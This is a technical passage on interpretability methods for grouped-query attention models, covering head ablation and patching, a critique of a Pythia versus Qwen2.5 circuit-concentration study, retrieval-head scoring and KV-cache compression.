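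Setting a head's output to zero removes the head, and setting a value to zero removes one token's contribution to every head in the group. Setting a key to zero only makes the token's score zero, and the token can still receive attention. In Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, most tokens score between about 0 and −12, so zeroing one of their keys would usually increase the attention that token gets. Setting the query to zero makes the head attend equally to all tokens. Replacing a key or query with one from another input is therefore more informative. Under RoPE, the replacement should come from the same position or from before the rotation, because otherwise it changes the token's apparent position as well as its content.

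Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review work that removes a head's output by setting it to zero and work that replaces it with its average over a dataset. Using the average is less likely to push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. In Qwen2.5, for example, the value biases add a constant vector to each head's output, which is the same at every position on every input because attention weights sum to one. Zeroing the output removes this constant, and later layers may depend on it even if they use nothing else the head writes.

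Later heads can also compensate for a missing one. When Tan and colleagues chose which heads of Qwen3-1.7B should keep full attention, they prevented this by holding all later attention outputs at their original values. They worked with pairs of long prompts that differed only in the answer, such as one number replaced by another of the same length. They then swapped in one query head's output from the changed prompt and computed

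$$\text{importance} = \frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{changed}}}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the original answer over the other one, measured in logits. A value of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and 1 means that it had as much effect as changing the prompt itself. Tan and colleagues then looked for earlier heads that feed the important ones. For retrieval from long texts, they found almost all of the effect within about two rounds of this search.

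### Order and reporting

In a model such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, an analyst could run the interventions in this order:

1. Remove the output of each query head separately. With 28 layers of 12 heads, this takes 336 runs.
2. Remove each group by zeroing or averaging its values at all positions, which takes 56 runs. Compare the damage with that from removing its heads one at a time.
3. For the heads that matter, replace the query with one from another input and check where the attention moves.
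4. Replace the key, and then the value, at the tokens those heads attend to. Do this first for the whole group and then only in one head's copy.

Starting with the 56 groups would take less compute but could miss heads whose effects cancel out. Elhelo and Geva found groups in which one head promotes the tokens that another suppresses, so removing both at once might have little effect.

If the comparison in the second step shows that removing the group does about as much damage as removing its most important head, that head probably accounts for most of the group's effect. If removing the group does much more damage than all the single removals combined, the heads can probably substitute for one another. Kadem and Zheng point out that such redundancy makes a single component's importance ambiguous, because removing either of two equivalent heads does little damage while removing both does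 a lot.

A report of an ablation should state which vector the analyst changed, what replaced it, at which positions, and how many query heads and KV heads the change affected. "We removed head 6" is ambiguous in a grouped model, so the report should instead say something like "We zeroed the values of KV head 1, which six query heads use." *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), for example, defines a "masked head" in its appendix as a KV head whose four query heads can attend to only part of the text, and adds that their outputs are not zeroed.

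*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) describes selecting query heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and then fine-tuning the values of the KV heads they use. Choosing one query head from each of a layer's four groups selects all four KV heads, so the fine-tuning affects all 28 query heads in the layer, not just the four chosen.

### Pythia and Qwen2.5 compared

Researchers often expect larger models to be harder to interpret. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the type of attention matters more than size. He compared three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA, on three tasks:

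- **Indirect object identification:** the model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to supply the recipient's name. Venkatesh measured how much higher the right name's logit is than the wrong one's.
- **Induction:** the model continues a repeated sequence of random tokens. He used 200 sequences.
- **Factual recall:** the model completes facts with one-token answers, such as the capital of France. He wrote 493 facts and tested each model both on the facts it knew and on those that all three models in its family knew.

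For each task, he ranked the heads and removed them one after another until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many removals this took.

| Model | Query heads / KV heads per layer | Indirect object | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts its family shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 / 12 | 5 | could not do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 / 16 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
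| Pythia-6.9B | 32 / 32 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 / 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 / 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 / 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that GQA concentrates circuits, by which he means the sets of heads that a behaviour depends on. He also found that the same head was most important for factual recall on both sets of facts in each Qwen2.5 model, while the most important head differed between the sets in the two larger Pythia models. He therefore considers GQA models easier to study and more promising for safety monitoring, and suggests that large deployed models may be more interpretable than researchers assume.

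### What one removal removes

These counts are comparable only if removing a head means the same thing in both families, and the paper leaves this unclear. The labels seem to refer to query heads, since they run up to 10 in a model with only two KV heads per layer. But Venkatesh also describes zeroing values, and explains the concentration by saying that removing one KV head disables all the query heads that share it.

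The head labels suggest that each removal in Qwen2.5 disabled a whole group. If it did, all the query heads in a group would get the same score, and a sorted list would show them in numerical order. The five most important heads for the indirect object task are heads 0 to 4 of layer 23 in the 0.5B model, 6 to 10 of layer 0 in the 1.5B model, and 1 to 5 of layer 0 in the 7B model. Each list is in numerical order and stays within one group, whereas the Pythia lists mix heads from different layers.

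For factual recall, the top heads in the three Qwen2.5 models are 7, 6 and 0, each the first head in its group. If every position in a group were equally likely, the chance of this would be about 1 in 294. The 7B model's list for the indirect object task fits this pattern less well because it starts with head 1, the second in its group.

Counting query heads changes the comparison. One removal would disable seven heads in the 0.5B and 7B models and six in the 1.5B model. For the indirect object task, Qwen2.5 would need six or seven heads, compared with two to five in Pythia. For induction, six removals could disable up to 36 heads in the 1.5B model and 42 in the 7B model, more than Pythia's 22 and 28. The true numbers could be lower, because several of the six labels may belong to the same group, and induction may not need every disabled head. The results therefore do not establish that induction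 is more concentrated in either family.

The difference in factual recall remains after this recount in most cases. Six or seven heads are far fewer than the 50 to 135 required for Pythia on shared facts. The exception is Pythia-6.9B, for which four heads were enough on the facts it recalled itself, but 93 were required on the shared facts. The choice of facts can therefore matter as much as the difference between families.

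The paper also gives two different counts of removals for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The results table and one sentence give one removal, but another sentence in the same section gives eight. If eight is right and each removal disabled a different group, the model would need up to 56 query heads, slightly more than the 50 for Pythia-1.4B.

### Damage in the first layer

In the 1.5B and 7B models, the component that matters most for factual recall is in layer 0. According to the paper's text, removing KV head 1 of that layer reduces the 1.5B model's accuracy to 1.7%. The paper's table gives the same figure for removing all the heads in layer 0, so either the match is a coincidence or both descriptions refer to the same experiment.

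Every later layer reads what layer 0 writes, so removing part of layer 0 can disrupt the model without revealing anything specific about facts. The results suggest this, because layer 0 is also the most important layer for the indirect object task in both models. A component that all later processing depends on would rank first on any task and with any set of facts, which could explain why the Qwen2.5 results look so stable.

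As a control, Venkatesh removed a randomly chosen head from a middle layer and saw no damage. This shows that the models can lose some heads without harm, but not that the layer-0 component has a particular role. Better controls would be to remove the other KV heads in layer 0, replace the values with their average instead of zero, and measure the loss on ordinary text. If removing the component ruins predictions of all kinds, it is necessary but not specific to the task.

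Another weakness of the indirect object task is that the models only slightly preferred the right name to begin with. The logit differences correspond to odds of 1.3 to 1.7 in favour of the right name in Pythia and 1.5 to 3.9 in Qwen2.5. An 80% loss is therefore a small change in absolute terms, at least in the weaker models.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of attention type from that of training, because the two model families differ in their data, tokeniser and training recipe. The prompts also differ, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. The "shared" facts are shared only within each family, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5. He calls for a comparison of matched models trained with and without GQA. The matched models that Zhang and colleagues trained would allow this, though the largest has only 773 million parameters.

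### Whether heads in a group share a role

Removing a whole group would be a reasonable substitute for removing one head if the heads in a group usually did the same job. Venkatesh's lists of neighbouring heads are not evidence that they do if each removal disabled the whole group, because heads in the same group would then get equal scores even if their jobs differed.

Studies that measure heads separately have found both similarities and differences within groups. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often write the same kind of information, while Cheng and colleagues found two heads in one group that favour different offsets.

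Retrieval heads would be a good test because researchers have scored them in many models. A retrieval head attends to the relevant words in a long text while the model repeats them. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model about it. A head scores a point each time the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is the same token the model is producing. The head's retrieval score is its points divided by the length of the sentence. They averaged this score over 600 examples and counted heads with at least 0.01 as retrieval heads. Across five languages, they found 203 among the 784 query heads of Qwen2.5-7B and 183 among the 1,024 of Llama 3.1 8B.

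They also masked the 25 highest-scoring heads by changing those heads' attention scores before the softmax, which leaves the shared keys and values intact. The table shows average accuracy in percent on a reasoning test in five languages.

| Model | No heads masked | 25 random heads | 25 retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 |

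In Llama, masking 25 query heads, fewer than 3% of the total, more than halves accuracy. The other heads in those groups still have the same keys and values but do not make up for the loss. This suggests that heads in a group do not all have the same function, unless many of the 25 come from the same few groups.

Patel and colleagues do not report how their retrieval heads are distributed among groups, but the counts show what to look for:

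| Model | Groups | Groups with a retrieval head if roles are fully shared | If retrieval heads are spread at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 112 | 29 | about 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 46 | about 140 |

The two possibilities are far apart, so anyone with the list of heads could tell them apart by counting.

### Cache compression

Work on shrinking the KV cache offers indirect evidence, because it has to turn judgments about individual heads into decisions about groups. Go and Park (2026) explain in *PeekKV* that deleting a token saves memory only when it can be dropped for every head in the group. They therefore sum the heads' scores and keep more tokens for groups with a high total. *LouisKV* (2025) averages the heads' attention instead.

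Selecting heads individually can therefore require much more memory in a grouped model. *RazorAttention* (2024) keeps the full cache for about 15% of heads: the 14% with the highest induction scores and the 1% that attend most to earlier copies of the current token. If those heads were spread at random over groups of four, 48% of the groups would have to keep their full cache, compared with 15% if all heads in each group had the same role.

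Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, avoid this problem by testing whole groups from the start. They give each KV head a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which mixes two kinds of attention:

$$\alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{attention to the first and most recent tokens only}$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and lowers the gates as far as it can while keeping the model's final hidden states close to the original ones on a task with ten hidden passkeys. If a gate stays high, Xiao and colleagues call its head a retrieval head. In a grouped model, this label applies to a KV head and all the query heads that use it. It also differs in meaning from Patel and colleagues' label because it depends on the effect on the model's output, not on where a head attends.

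Xiao and colleagues matched the accuracy of full attention on a retrieval test while keeping it for 25% of heads in an MHA model and 50% of KV heads in a GQA model. If a quarter of the query heads in the GQA model also needed the whole text, and each group had four query heads, 25% of groups would need full attention with those heads packed into the same groups, and 68% with them spread at random. The reported 50% lies between these two figures, but the models differ in other ways, and the reported percentages are settings that worked well rather than counts of the heads that need the whole text.

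Tan and colleagues' HydraHead allows a similar estimate within a single model. They chose 25% of the query heads in Qwen3-1.7B to keep full attention, and the cache shrank to 35% of its original size. Two query heads share each KV head in this model. If the 35% reflects the KV heads that the chosen heads still use, about 60% of the chosen heads have a partner that was also chosen, compared with 25% if the choice were random. This could be because paired heads share roles, but it may only reflect depth, since heads that matter for retrieval are concentrated in the deeper layers. If the chosen heads were spread evenly over 12 of the 28 layers, 58% would have a chosen partner by chance.

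Yang and colleagues, who rank heads by the effective rank of their weights, tested three ways of combining head scores into a group score. On Llama 3.1 8B with half of the cache removed, the average result on 21 long-text tasks was 47.55 using the mean head score in each group, 47.60 using the lowest and 45.82 using the highest. They attribute the drop with the highest score to single heads with a high effective rank, which hide the retrieval heads in the same group. The three methods would give identical results if all heads in a group had the same effective rank, so at least some groups contain heads with different effective ranks, though the test does not show how many.

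Heads in different groups can also agree on which parts of a long text matter. *ProxyAttn* (2025) uses a few heads to estimate which parts matter to all the others. In a Llama model, one head was enough for all 32, while a Qwen model with seven query heads per group needed about four. The paper tentatively attributes the difference to the Qwen model's larger groups. Heads that agree in this way may still have different roles, because two heads can attend to the same passage and produce different outputs.

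*Grouped Query Experts* (2026) takes the opposite approach, treating the query heads in a group as separate experts. For each token, a small network selects which of these heads to run, while the shared keys and values stay the same. This design makes sense only if the heads in a group differ or can learn to differ.

### A direct test

No published study appears to compare retrieval or induction scores within groups against a suitable baseline. The comparison would need no new methods. An analyst could score every query head separately and then, within each layer, compare the score differences between heads in the same group with those between heads in different groups. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 48 same-group pairs and 448 different-group pairs. Comparing heads within a layer removes the effect of depth that complicates the HydraHead estimate.

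To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the analyst would randomly divide the heads of each layer into groups of four many times and repeat the calculation each time. This also avoids treating heads in a group as independent samples. The same procedure on an MHA model, with neighbouring heads treated as groups, should show no effect.

The scores should all come from the same stage of processing. Go and Park ranked heads by how strongly they attend to a single token in the prompt, and found that the ranking changes when the model goes from processing the prompt to generating the answer. The ranking over the whole answer had a correlation of 0.58 with the ranking at the last prompt token and 0.77 with the ranking at the first answer token. In code, the first few tokens are often just formatting, and the correlation reached 0.77 only at the first token with real content.

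Similar scores would show that the heads in a group attend alike, but not that they have the same function, because each has its own output matrix. Removing pairs of heads would test whether their functions overlap. If heads in a group can replace each other, removing two at once should harm performance more than the sum of the harms from removing each alone, and this excess should be larger than for two heads from different groups in the same layer.
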